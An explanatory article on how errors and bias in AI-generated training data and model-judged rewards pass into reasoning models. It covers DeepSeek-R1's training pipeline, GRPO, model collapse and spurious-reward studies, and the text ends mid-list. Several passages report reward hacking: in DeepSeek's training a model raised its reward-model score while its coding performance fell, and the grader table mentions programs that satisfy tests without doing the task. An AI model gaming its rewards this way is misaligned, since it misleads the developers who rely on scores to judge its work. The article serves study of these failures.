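# Errors and bias in AI-generated data and AI-judged rewards for training reasoning models

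## How models learn to reason from data and rewards made by other models

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. Developers train these models largely on synthetic data, which Nathan Lambert defines in *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training as any training data that another AI model at least partly generated. The models also learn from rewards, which are numerical scores for their answers. These scores often come from another model, and sometimes from the model being trained.

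Models can pass on their faults through both the training data they write and the rewards they assign. If a model that writes training data gets some type of problem wrong, its solutions teach the next model the same mistake. Training also produces more of any type of answer that the model assigning rewards overrates. The trained model may then write data for its successors, and by the time anyone notices the fault, correcting the original source may no longer remove it.

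### The training stages

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. For example, pretraining raises the probability that the model predicts "Paris" after "The capital of France is". The resulting base model can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on the same kind of prediction, using chosen examples. For example, a developer supplies the question "What is 17 × 6?" with a worked solution that ends in 102, and training makes each token of that solution more likely. Training doesn't check the arithmetic, so if the solution ended in 112, it would make 112 more likely instead.

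In distillation, a teacher model writes the examples and a student model trains on them: a large model solves 100,000 algebra problems step by step, say, and a small model learns to reproduce the solutions. Lambert separates two uses of the word. In the older, technical sense the student matches the teacher's full probability distribution over possible next tokens. In everyday use the student simply does SFT on text that a stronger model produced. A short identity connects the two. With $q$ for the teacher's distribution and $p$ for the student's, the quantity that SFT minimises is

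$$H(q,p) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p).$$

The first term, the teacher's entropy, does not depend on the student, so training can lower only the second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's, and it reaches zero when the student matches the teacher exactly, including the teacher's mistakes.

In reinforcement learning (RL), by contrast, the model writes its own answers. Each complete answer, including its reasoning, is called a rollout. A grader gives each rollout a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring rollouts more likely. For example, if a model attempts an equation sixteen times, training raises the probability of the attempts that end in the right number. The grader can be a mechanical check, such as an answer key or a software test, and the reward is then called verifiable. It can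 also be a reward model, which has been trained on examples of preferred and rejected answers to predict a score, or an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to grade.

### One documented pipeline: DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and later published a peer-reviewed paper about it in *Nature*. The paper's supplement shows where models generated the training data and where they judged it.

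DeepSeek pretrained its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 14.8 trillion tokens and deliberately included no synthetic data. But some of the crawled web pages contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models, according to the supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). DeepSeek's researchers have said that R1's success did not depend on training on its rivals' output, as Scientific American reported in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Even if that is true, the OpenAI answers in the crawled pages mean that a developer can inherit errors from another company's model through the open web without choosing to.

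The team's first reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, skipped SFT. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied RL to the base model with two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for setting the reasoning apart in the required format. In 10,400 training steps, accuracy on AIME 2024, an American competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Neither reward came from a model. The team avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because it had observed reward hacking during large-scale RL, where the model being trained learned to exploit flaws in the reward.

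R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 in further stages. It started with a few thousand "cold-start" examples, mostly written by models. R1-Zero wrote several reasoning traces for each prompt, and software kept the readable ones with correct final answers. Human annotators rewrote some traces in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people then checked the rewrites. DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose chat model, refined the wording and translated mixed-language traces into the language of the question.

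An earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, also wrote part of a grader. The programming-contest sites Codeforces and AtCoder do not publish their test cases, so the model wrote programs that generate test inputs for 7,655 of their problems. The team discarded tests that gave wrong results on submissions known to be correct, then selected tests that exposed flaws in submissions known to be wrong.

The first RL stage again used rule-based rewards, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. The *Nature* supplement lists about 26,000 prompts in mathematics, 17,000 in code, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because, according to the supplement, it is difficult to determine whether a proof is correct, so the model practised only the kinds of problem that DeepSeek could grade.

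The team next built the dataset that all the later steps depend on. The model from the first RL stage wrote several solutions to each of a large set of prompts, and the team kept only the correct ones (rejection sampling). When rules could not determine whether a solution was correct, DeepSeek-V3 compared it with the question and the reference answer and labelled it "correct" or "incorrect". This yielded about 600,000 reasoning examples. The team added about 200,000 examples on writing, translation, factual questions and similar tasks. Some of them came from DeepSeek-V3's own fine-tuning data, and for some DeepSeek-V3 wrote a chain of thought, which human annotators checked. The full set holds 804,745 samples, or about 4.3 billion tokens.

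Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on this set, instead of continuing from the model that had gone through RL. Whatever the first RL stage had taught therefore reached the final R1 only as text. A filter on final answers also passes solutions that contain errors but still reach the right answer.

Reward models were first used in the second RL stage, which lasted 1,700 steps. To train a reward model for helpfulness, Guo and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 compare pairs of answers and kept 66,000 pairs on which it showed a clear preference. They trained another for safety on 106,000 prompts with model-written responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe". They used these rewards only in the last 400 steps because longer exposure led to reward hacking, in which the helpfulness score rose while performance on Codeforces problems fell. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*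 (2024), a survey since extended to cover R1, the stages come in this order because learned preference rewards are workable only after the earlier stages have made the model's reasoning solid.

Finally, DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models from the open Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on the same 800,000 samples. If DeepSeek-V3 had wrongly approved some type of solution while the set was being prepared, the error would have entered the training data of all seven models trained on the set.

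### How a reward changes the model

R1 trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an RL method that scores each rollout against the others for the same question. If a question has $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the "advantage" of rollout $i$ is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

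If the grader gives two of eight rollouts a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The normalized reward is (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 for each of the two and (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58 for each of the six. Training then raises the probability of the text in the two rewarded rollouts and lowers the probability of the text in the other six, in proportion to these numbers.

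The reward is the only information about the answer that the formula uses. Suppose the right answer is 12, but a typo in the answer key changes it to 21, and two rollouts happen to end in 21. Those two get +1.73, while the rollouts that correctly reached 12 get −0.58.

Mistakenly accepting a wrong answer does more harm on hard questions. When a fraction $p$ of the rollouts earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, each rewarded rollout has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which grows as $p$ shrinks. One acceptance in eight gives +2.65, and one in sixteen, the group size DeepSeek used, gives +3.87. If a question is so hard that all sixteen rollouts are wrong, a reliable grader gives every one of them 0, and the advantages carry no signal. But if the grader accepts one of them by mistake, that wrong answer gets the largest advantage possible in a group of sixteen.

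GRPO has two brakes. It clips the ratio between a rollout's new and old probability, so that one update cannot gain by moving too far, and it subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference model. In full, the method maximises the average over questions of

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big),$$

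where $\rho_i$ is that probability ratio, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model. Neither brake has any information about whether the grader was right. The second is also weaker than it looks. For R1-Zero the team set $\beta$ to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps. The penalty therefore tied the model to its own recent past, and any fault that took hold in one block of 400 steps was already part of the reference for the next.

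### What had changed by 2026

DeepSeek was cautious with model-made rewards in R1, but a later generation of its models relies on them much more. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes dropping conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. Instead, the researchers write rubrics, and a "generative" reward model reasons about each answer before scoring it. The model in training is also the reward model, and RL improves both its answering and its judging. The researchers call the resulting scores highly robust and say the approach needs only a minimal set of human annotations. A drawback is that if the model lacks the knowledge to answer a question correctly, it probably also lacks the knowledge to grade the answer.

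A rubric is a list of criteria for one particular prompt. Lambert gives the example of a museum curator who wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. Some criteria are hard rules (exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period) and others are softer (clear organisation, engaging language). An LLM judge checks the answer against each item, and the results add up to a reward. Language models often write the rubrics too, in which case models produce the answer, the criteria and the marks. One prompt for generating rubrics calls for 7 to 20 weighted items, including "pitfalls" that subtract points.

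In some methods, a model also proposes the tasks that another model solves, and the difficulty is adjusted as the solver improves. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) review these methods in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*. They place current practice on a scale of five levels, from L0, where people judge individual answers, to L4, an idealised loop in which the model, its rewards, its tasks and its practice environments all develop together. They warn that at the higher levels the parts may adapt to one another while performance by any independent standard stalls or declines.

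The fourth change concerns distillation. DeepSeek-V4's further training largely follows that of an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, but replaces the mixed RL stage with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teachers grade it token by token. DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, each with its own SFT and GRPO, and then merged them into one student by minimising

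$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}),$$

where $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. The student pays a penalty wherever it puts probability on a token that the specialist considers unlikely. Many implementations treat this as ordinary RL with an advantage for each token, equal to the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's. If the teacher gives a token 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the advantage is +0.69; swap the numbers and it is −0.69. DeepSeek instead compares the full distributions over the vocabulary, because the single-token estimate made training unstable.

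A student that trains only on a teacher's text gets no practice recovering from its own mistakes, and one odd token can lead it into contexts it has not seen in training. Lambert explains, by analogy with results on imitation learning, that the accumulated error over an answer of length $L$ can grow with $L^2$ under ordinary distillation, but with $L$ when the student trains on its own text. Training on its own text addresses the student's errors relative to the teacher but does not correct the teacher's errors. In V4, a mistake in a specialist's grader can shape the specialist, which then scores the student at every token.

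A developer without a stronger teacher model can use the model being trained as its own teacher. For Composer 2.5, a coding model from the software company Cursor, a judge checked rollouts against a list of common bugs and inserted a hint wherever it found a bug. Cursor then trained the model towards what it would have written if shown the hint. If the judge flags a bug that is not there, the model learns to avoid working code.

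### What each grader can get wrong

Five kinds of grader recur in the research, and they fail in different ways.

| Grader | How it sets the reward | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Compares the final answer with a stored one | The stored answer is wrong; the matching software rejects a right answer in an unfamiliar format; bad reasoning reaches the right answer |
| Software test | Runs the submitted program on chosen inputs | The tests miss a bug; a faulty test fails a working program; the program satisfies the tests without doing the task |
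| Reward model | Predicts a score from past preferences | It reproduces the slant of whoever gave the preferences; its scores become unreliable on text unlike its training data |
| LLM judge | Reads the answer, often with a rubric or reference, and gives a verdict | It overlooks mistakes it would make itself; known biases include favouring its own writing or the answer in a certain position |
| The model's own vote | Takes the most common of many sampled answers as correct (a pseudo-label) | A mistake that most samples share wins the vote |

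Rewards lower in the table rely less on evidence from outside the model. Yang and colleagues argue that this makes them more vulnerable to poor calibration, exploitation and correlated errors, where the model and grader get the same items wrong. The table does not rank rewards by quality, however. A good judge with a reference answer may well be more reliable than a sloppy answer key, which also looks objective despite its errors.

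A reward model that is accurate at the start of RL training can become inaccurate as training continues. Its training data covers a tiny fraction of the answers a model could write, and RL steadily moves the model being trained towards answers further from that data. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) points out that the scores then become extrapolations, and a small change of wording can shift a score substantially.

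Wrong verdicts do less damage when they are random than when they err in the same direction. If a grader flips 10% of its verdicts at random, a correct answer earns the reward 90% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time. Correct answers then earn 0.8 more on average, compared with 1 more under a perfect grader. In general, a flip rate of $e$ leaves a gap of $1 - 2e$, which stays positive as long as fewer than half the verdicts are flipped. Learning becomes slower and noisier, but it still tends in the right direction.

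Systematic error pushes a model in a consistent direction. A grader that overrates long answers does so on question after question, so the effects accumulate and more training data reinforces the bias. Wrong entries in an answer key fall between random and systematic error. They may be scattered at random across a dataset, but each one causes the same grading error whenever its question comes up.

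Lambert cites a rule of thumb that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data has low noise and high bias. For its helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order, and averaged the four scores. This reduces random error and evens out any preference for the answer that comes first. The team also kept the preferred and rejected answers at comparable lengths overall, to counter a bias towards long ones. Both precautions required the team to anticipate the bias. Averaging does not remove a bias that appears in all four judgments and that nobody has thought to control for.

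Faults of accuracy also differ from social or political bias. A wrong sum or a program that crashes is a fault of accuracy, which an independent check can in principle detect. Bias lies in which answers a model favours, softens or leaves out. DeepSeek-R1, for example, withholds or slants answers on subjects that the Chinese government censors. Every sentence of a biased answer can be true. An answer key for mathematics cannot detect such bias, and an LLM judge that shares the bias may reward it. Inaccuracy and bias can overlap, since denying a documented event is both false and slanted, but they need different tests.

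### Why developers accept the risk

The most obvious reason to use data and rewards made by other models is cost. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs from $1 to more than $10, and a model's label less than a cent. At those prices, human labels for the 66,000 pairs behind R1's helpfulness reward model would have cost at least $66,000 and perhaps ten times that, while four model judgments of each pair would cost less than $2,700. DeepSeek estimates that all of R1's training cost $294,000, including $10,000 to create the SFT data. This estimate prices computing time at rental rates and excludes the base model.

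RL can also produce too many outputs for people to grade. R1-Zero's training generated 512 rollouts per step, about 5.3 million in all, and a single rollout could be tens of thousands of tokens long. A person reading one every ten minutes, full time, would need more than 400 years. RL on this scale needs an automatic grader, so in practice, tasks without an answer key or a test have to be graded by a model.

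The third problem is that suitable experts are scarce, which money does not entirely solve. Yang and colleagues note that as tasks approach or exceed expert difficulty, the people who evaluate answers may need a model's help to find the errors. Guo and colleagues argue, more contentiously, that human solutions are not always the best training data, because people tend to leave out the checking and second thoughts that a model benefits from. R1-Zero's results give this argument some support in mathematics, where a rule could confirm the answers, but much less in fields where no such rule exists.

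According to Lambert, synthetic data has largely replaced human data in SFT, but leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and benchmarks still need people to provide a reference point. Some research finds that it works best to send the hard cases to humans and most of the rest to models. This helps only if someone can tell which cases are hard, and cases where a model makes confident, systematic errors do not look hard.

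### Three questions to ask of any fault

Faults in the data or the rewards vary in how much harm they do. Three questions help distinguish the possibilities, and DeepSeek's trouble with its helpfulness reward model shows how they differ.

A fault in the data or rewards has passed to a model if the model shows it more often than a comparable model that was not trained on them. This happened at DeepSeek, where a model learned to get higher scores from the reward model at the expense of its programming performance.

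A student model may repeat its teacher's mistake less often than the teacher, equally often, or more often, and the rate may rise with further training or from one generation of models to the next. In DeepSeek's case, the gap between reward and coding performance widened as training continued.

A fault is more serious if it remains, in the same model or in models that learned from it, after developers correct the data or replace the grader. Removing such an entrenched fault takes more than fixing its source. DeepSeek limited the damage from preference rewards by using them only in the last 400 training steps, but this does not show whether training on sound rewards would have undone the damage.

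## Model collapse: training each model on the last one's text

When one model trains on another's text and then writes the training text for a third, mistakes can build up along the chain. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse. The concern became widely known in 2024, when *Nature* published *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, in which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues argued that indiscriminate training on model-written text causes irreversible defects.

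Researchers describe two stages of model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses information about the rare cases in the original data, called its tails. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has far less variety.

### The experiment behind the warning

The team fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia text. They then cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original, which they used to train the next model. That model wrote the training data for the one after it, and so on.

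The team measured the damage in perplexity, which reflects how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 34 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125m scored 115 on the Wikipedia text before fine-tuning and 34 after it. In generations trained only on model-written text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. In a second version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and perplexity rose only slightly. But this version ran for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the retained text.

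One prompt was about medieval church towers. The first model continued with church architecture but wrongly dated an 18th-century church to the late 19th century. The fifth-generation model produced a long list of languages, and the ninth produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Shumailov and colleagues also used the first model to measure how probable its successors' text was. Later generations produced more and more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also some that it would almost never have produced. So ordinary output became less varied, while new errors accumulated in the improbable text.

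The experiment is limited as a forecast because the model was tiny and the team generated its text with beam search, which keeps only the most probable continuations and so discards unusual text before any training. Experiments in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) confirm that the method of generating text affects how far models collapse. According to Science News' *Here’s why turning to AI to train future AIs*, Shumailov thought ordinary users were unlikely to notice collapse, because large companies check their data for drift. He was more worried about people who build models on a smaller scale.

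### Why rare content goes first

Suppose that some rare fact appears in 1% of the sentences a model writes, and the next model trains on 100 of the model's sentences. The chance that none of the 100 mentions the fact is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If none does, and the next model reproduces the frequencies in its training data, the fact is lost permanently. The chance of losing it rises to about 53% after two generations. A fact that appears in 10% of sentences has about a one in 38,000 chance of being lost in the first generation.

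Larger samples slow this process, but some items will always be rare enough to miss. Shumailov and colleagues prove that such a chain, with samples of fixed size and no fresh data, ends with a single item repeated forever. Each item's chance of being the one that remains equals its original frequency, so the 1% fact disappears in 99 chains out of 100 and becomes the only item in the other. Chance alone likewise usually removes a rare error but occasionally makes it universal.

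Variety also shrinks when a normal distribution is repeatedly refitted to its own samples. If each generation draws 100 numbers from the current distribution and fits the next one to them by maximum likelihood, the fitted variance is on average 99/100 of the previous one. This is because the fitted variance is measured from the sample's own mean, which is always closer to the sample, in average squared distance, than the true mean is. After 100 generations, the expected variance is $0.99^{100}$ of the original, again about 37%.

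Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects this bias and keeps the expected variance constant, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero. Each refit multiplies the variance by a random factor. A few chains with very high variance keep the average constant, while the variance of a typical chain falls to about 36% of its starting value after 100 generations.

### Adding to the old data instead of replacing it

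These examples assume that each generation discards the previous one's data. Developers usually keep older data, and old web pages do not vanish when new ones appear. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared discarding old data with keeping it. They trained sequences of small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on short children's stories, and either replaced the previous dataset with each model's stories or added the stories to it.

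With replacement, the error on held-out stories rose from generation to generation. With accumulation, it stayed level or fell. Since an accumulating dataset is also a growing one, the team ran a control in which the data grew just as fast but consisted only of synthetic stories from the latest model. Error rose again, though more slowly, so the amount of data does not explain the result. (The "original" stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the first dataset, whoever wrote it.)

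The same paper explains the difference with linear regression. Let $d$ be the number of inputs, $T$ the number of examples that each generation adds and $\sigma^2$ the noise in their labels. After $n$ generations the expected error is

$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\, n, \qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \le \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}.$$

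After 100 generations, replacing the data each time gives 100 times the first model's squared error, while accumulating it gives only 1.63 times. Generation $i$ contributes a fraction $1/i$ of the accumulated data, so its noise shifts the fitted model $1/i$ as much as it would under replacement and adds $1/i^2$ as much squared error.

Accumulating data stops the error from growing without limit but never removes the error already there. In the formula for the fitted model, the noise of the first dataset keeps its full weight in every later generation, the noise of the second keeps half, and so on. In some cases the error also keeps growing. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces, error rose slowly despite accumulation, and details such as glasses tended to disappear from the generated faces.

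The bound also depends on each generation adding the same amount of text. If each added ten times as much as the last, the newest text would make up about 90% of the data, which is close to replacing the old data. The web is not at that point. Kumari reports in *What happens when AI learns from info increasingly shaped by AI itself?* that a Pew Research Center analysis of nearly 490,000 web pages found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of its July 2026 sample. The share was more than a third among pages published after ChatGPT's release and about 1% among government and university pages. These signs don't prove that a model wrote a particular page.

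Kumari also describes how one product review can become a summary, then a buying guide, then a rewritten guide. A mistake in the review then appears on several sites that look like independent sources. If a model trains on all of them, the mistake appears in its training data more often than an accumulation experiment with equal batches would suggest.

Developers may also be unable to train on all the data that has accumulated. In the experiments in *Collapse or Thrive*, models trained on all the data remained stable even as the share of original data approached zero, but performance declined gradually when each generation could train on only a fixed-size subset.

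Fresh human data improves the picture. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, analyse a chain in which every generation adds both new real data and new synthetic data to the pile. They prove that the models approach the true distribution $\mathbb{P}_0$, with a distance after $t$ generations of at most the order of

$$t^{-\min(p,\alpha)},$$

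ignoring a logarithmic factor when $p = \alpha$. Here $\alpha$ is the real share of each new batch, and $p$ describes how fast the training method improves with clean data. Suppose $p$ is 0.5. If 60% of each batch is real, halving the bound takes four times as many generations. If only 10% is real, it takes $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as many, which is little comfort to anyone training a model. The proof also assumes that the method would recover the truth from enough clean data, whatever the truth happens to be.

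### Selecting the synthetic data

Developers can also check synthetic data before training on it. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, trained a model to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices, a task whose answers a computer can verify. The model's top answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. At least one of its 50 best candidates was that accurate for 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate to which it assigned the highest probability was that accurate for only 19.2%, so the model often failed to select an accurate answer it had produced.

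The team then had the model label up to 10 million new matrices and trained a fresh model on the results. When the labels weren't checked, the new model was worse than the one that generated them, despite training on 50 times as many examples. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. Even with a verifier that accepted every right answer and roughly half of the wrong ones, the new model beat the original.

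A short calculation shows why a poor verifier can suffice. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of synthetic answers is wrong, and that the verifier keeps a right answer with probability $\phi$ and a wrong one with probability $\psi$. Right answers outnumber wrong ones after selection if $(1-p)\phi > p\psi$, which means

$$p < p_\star = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}.$$

If the verifier keeps 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, $p_\star$ is 0.75, so the generator can be wrong up to three-quarters of the time. For a simple task with two possible labels, Feng and colleagues prove that a model trained on unlimited data is perfectly accurate if the generator's error rate is below $p_\star$, and predicts the wrong label every time if it is above.

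That result assumes the verifier's mistakes are independent from one example to the next. But its average error rates can hide a type of problem on which it accepts every wrong answer. For that type, $\psi/\phi$ is at least 1, and selection is no better than keeping everything. If the verifier also tends to reject right answers to those problems, selection makes the data worse.

A more capable model is not necessarily a better verifier. Feng and colleagues had Llama-2 write news summaries, then compared ways of choosing which ones to train on. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but its selection worked only about as well as random choice. Llama-2's own selection worked better than both, apparently because it favoured examples that were easy to learn. The best method chose the summaries that shared the most words with ones written by professionals. Training on that selection worked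 better than training on the full set of human summaries, but the method needed the human summaries to make the selection.

### Remedies without an outside check

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue on theoretical grounds, in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, that a model can prevent collapse without a verifier by filtering its output according to its own confidence. The eigenvalue experiment is a reason for caution, since the model's confidence there did not help find the right answer. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) also cites work by Qiao and colleagues showing that selection can speed up collapse when the selected data are biased.

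Another approach is to change the training objective, or "loss". *ForTIFAI* (2025) introduces one that ignores tokens the model already predicts with confidence above some threshold, such as 0.9, on the grounds that models tend to generate text they are confident in. Parker (2026) reported in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* that *npj Artificial Intelligence* had published the method.

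The researchers tested how long a model could keep answering questions about facts from its training text as each generation rewrote that text. Guessing would score 50%, and they counted anything below 75% as failure. With ordinary training, a one-billion-parameter Llama model failed between the first and second generations. With the new loss, it lasted about three generations, which the researchers describe as a 2.3-fold improvement, although they give 1.7 in their conclusion. On grade-school mathematics, the scores after five rounds were 6.2% and 5.9%, too low to show anything about reasoning. The method delays the decline, but it cannot tell true statements from false ones.

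Developers can also detect AI-written text and give it less weight in training. The detector in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* prevented collapse in both small models tested. Using it to train on equal amounts of human and synthetic text gave better results than training on the human text alone. Wang and colleagues doubt that filtering can work on the open web, where synthetic text is often hard to identify.

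### Whether bias grows along the chain

Suppose a model refers to an unnamed engineer as "he" 60% of the time and "she" 40%. If each new model learns these frequencies from a finite sample, the expected share of "he" stays at 60%, but chance moves it up or down in any one chain. Developers often generate text at a lower "temperature", which makes likely words likelier. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds of "he" over "she" are squared in every generation, so the share of "he" rises from 60% to 69%, 84% and 96% in three generations, even if every model learns its data perfectly. In the story experiments, error grew faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0, which is consistent with this effect.

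Wang and colleagues prove that if every new batch of human data has the same bias, the models converge on that biased distribution, but the bias does not grow larger than it was in the data. If developers gradually correct the new data, the models can still approach the true distribution, because the corrected data eventually outweigh the old. This is one of the few results on whether a fault in the models remains after its cause is corrected. It is fairly hopeful, but the improvement depends on someone recognising the bias and continuing to supply better data.

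Minority groups are especially vulnerable to the loss of rare content. Leqi Liu of the University of Texas at Austin told Science News that their members may express things differently, and that models would reproduce their way of writing less and less. Shumailov and colleagues make a similar point about fairness that follows from their theory, but their language experiment measured perplexity and did not track how any group fared.

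### What carries over to reasoning data

Training data for reasoning models, including R1's, has usually passed a check for correct answers. Text that has degenerated into nonsense will not end in the right answer to an algebra problem, so this kind of collapse is much less of a danger here. Correct solutions can still become less varied.

Suppose a model uses a standard method for 90% of problems and an unusual one for 10%. The standard method gives the right answer 90% of the time and the unusual one 50%. After filtering for correct answers, the unusual method makes up 5.8% of the solutions. If a new model learns these proportions and the process repeats, the unusual method's share falls to 3.3% and then 1.9%. Every solution in the data is correct, and average accuracy goes up.

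The loss lowers the success rate on problems that only the unusual method can solve. If the method always works on them, a group of sixteen attempts initially has an 81% chance of including at least one success. After three rounds of selection, that chance falls to 26%. When all sixteen attempts fail, GRPO has nothing to reinforce, so RL can do little to bring the method back. Problems that the model never solves also drop out of the filtered dataset.

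RL can narrow a model's methods in the same way. The review *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes reports that the spread of probability over possible tokens can shrink quickly during training. Some narrowing is desirable, since the model should stop giving wrong answers, but it becomes harmful when the model settles on a few approaches before trying enough of the valid ones.

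How well selection protects against collapse also depends on the selection method. A model's own majority vote favours answers that are already common, and even a perfect answer key cannot filter out traits that do not affect the answer. To counter the narrowing of methods, developers could borrow from the accumulation experiments and keep correct solutions from earlier generations in the training set. These solutions remain correct even if newer models stop producing them, and storing them costs little.

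## Wrong answer keys in mathematics and database training

Filtering solutions for correct answers, or rewarding correct answers in RL, should help only if the answer key is right. But in 2025, several groups reported that language models learn mathematics almost as well from wrong answers as from right ones. A 2026 reply found that many of the supposedly wrong answers were actually right.

### Gains from wrong and random rewards

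In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with rewards that ranged from accurate to meaningless. They tested each version on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Before RL, the model solved 49.4% of them.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
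| A particular wrong answer, taken from the model's own attempts | 24.1 |
| A coin flip, whatever the answer | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside a box, the usual format for final answers | 13.8 |

A coin flip contains no information about mathematics, so the model cannot have learned any from it. The method also did not work on most other models. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, reports that Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models improved little or got worse.

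*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to habits that Qwen acquired in pretraining, combined with GRPO's clipping, which limits how far an update can move a probability. Under a coin-flip reward, increases and decreases in a token's probability should cancel out on average, but clipping upsets this balance. For example, if the limit is 20% either way and a token has a probability of 0.9, the upper limit is 1.08 and the lower limit is 0.72. Because a probability can't exceed 1, clipping never stops an increase, but it does stop decreases below 0.72. Tokens that the model already favours therefore tend to become more likely.

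Spurious rewards strengthened one habit in particular, writing a short program as part of the reasoning. The share of answers that included such a program rose from about 65% to over 90%, and accuracy rose with it, according to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, in which Lambert, a co-author of the study, discusses the result. On this account, random rewards strengthened a habit that happened to be useful, and a model whose strongest habits are less useful would gain nothing.

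Others suspect that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Gupta and Joshi cite *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), in which researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The paper also found that, on fresh problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers of the network through which spurious rewards activate memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both the memorisation and the clipping explanations. It found gains in models outside the Qwen family and a clipping effect too small to explain them.

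The dispute is unresolved, but under any of these explanations, a model's score on an old benchmark can rise for reasons unrelated to the labels. That makes the score a poor test of whether wrong labels do harm.

### Were the wrong labels wrong?

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) rechecked a random sample of twenty answers that the original study had treated as wrong. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had produced them on DeepScaleR, a set of mathematics training problems. Eight of the twenty were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the key listed only one. In other cases, software had failed to recognise a correct answer in a different format.

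They then cleaned the whole set:

1. GPT-5 Pro, a model from OpenAI, received each problem with its original answer and listed all the correct answers.
2. A program called Math-Verify compared each supposedly wrong answer with this list.
3. GPT-5 looked for equivalent answers that Math-Verify had missed because of their format.
4. The researchers inspected 100 of GPT-5's judgments by hand, added the mistakes they found to its instructions and ran it again. In the final sample of 100 they found no errors.

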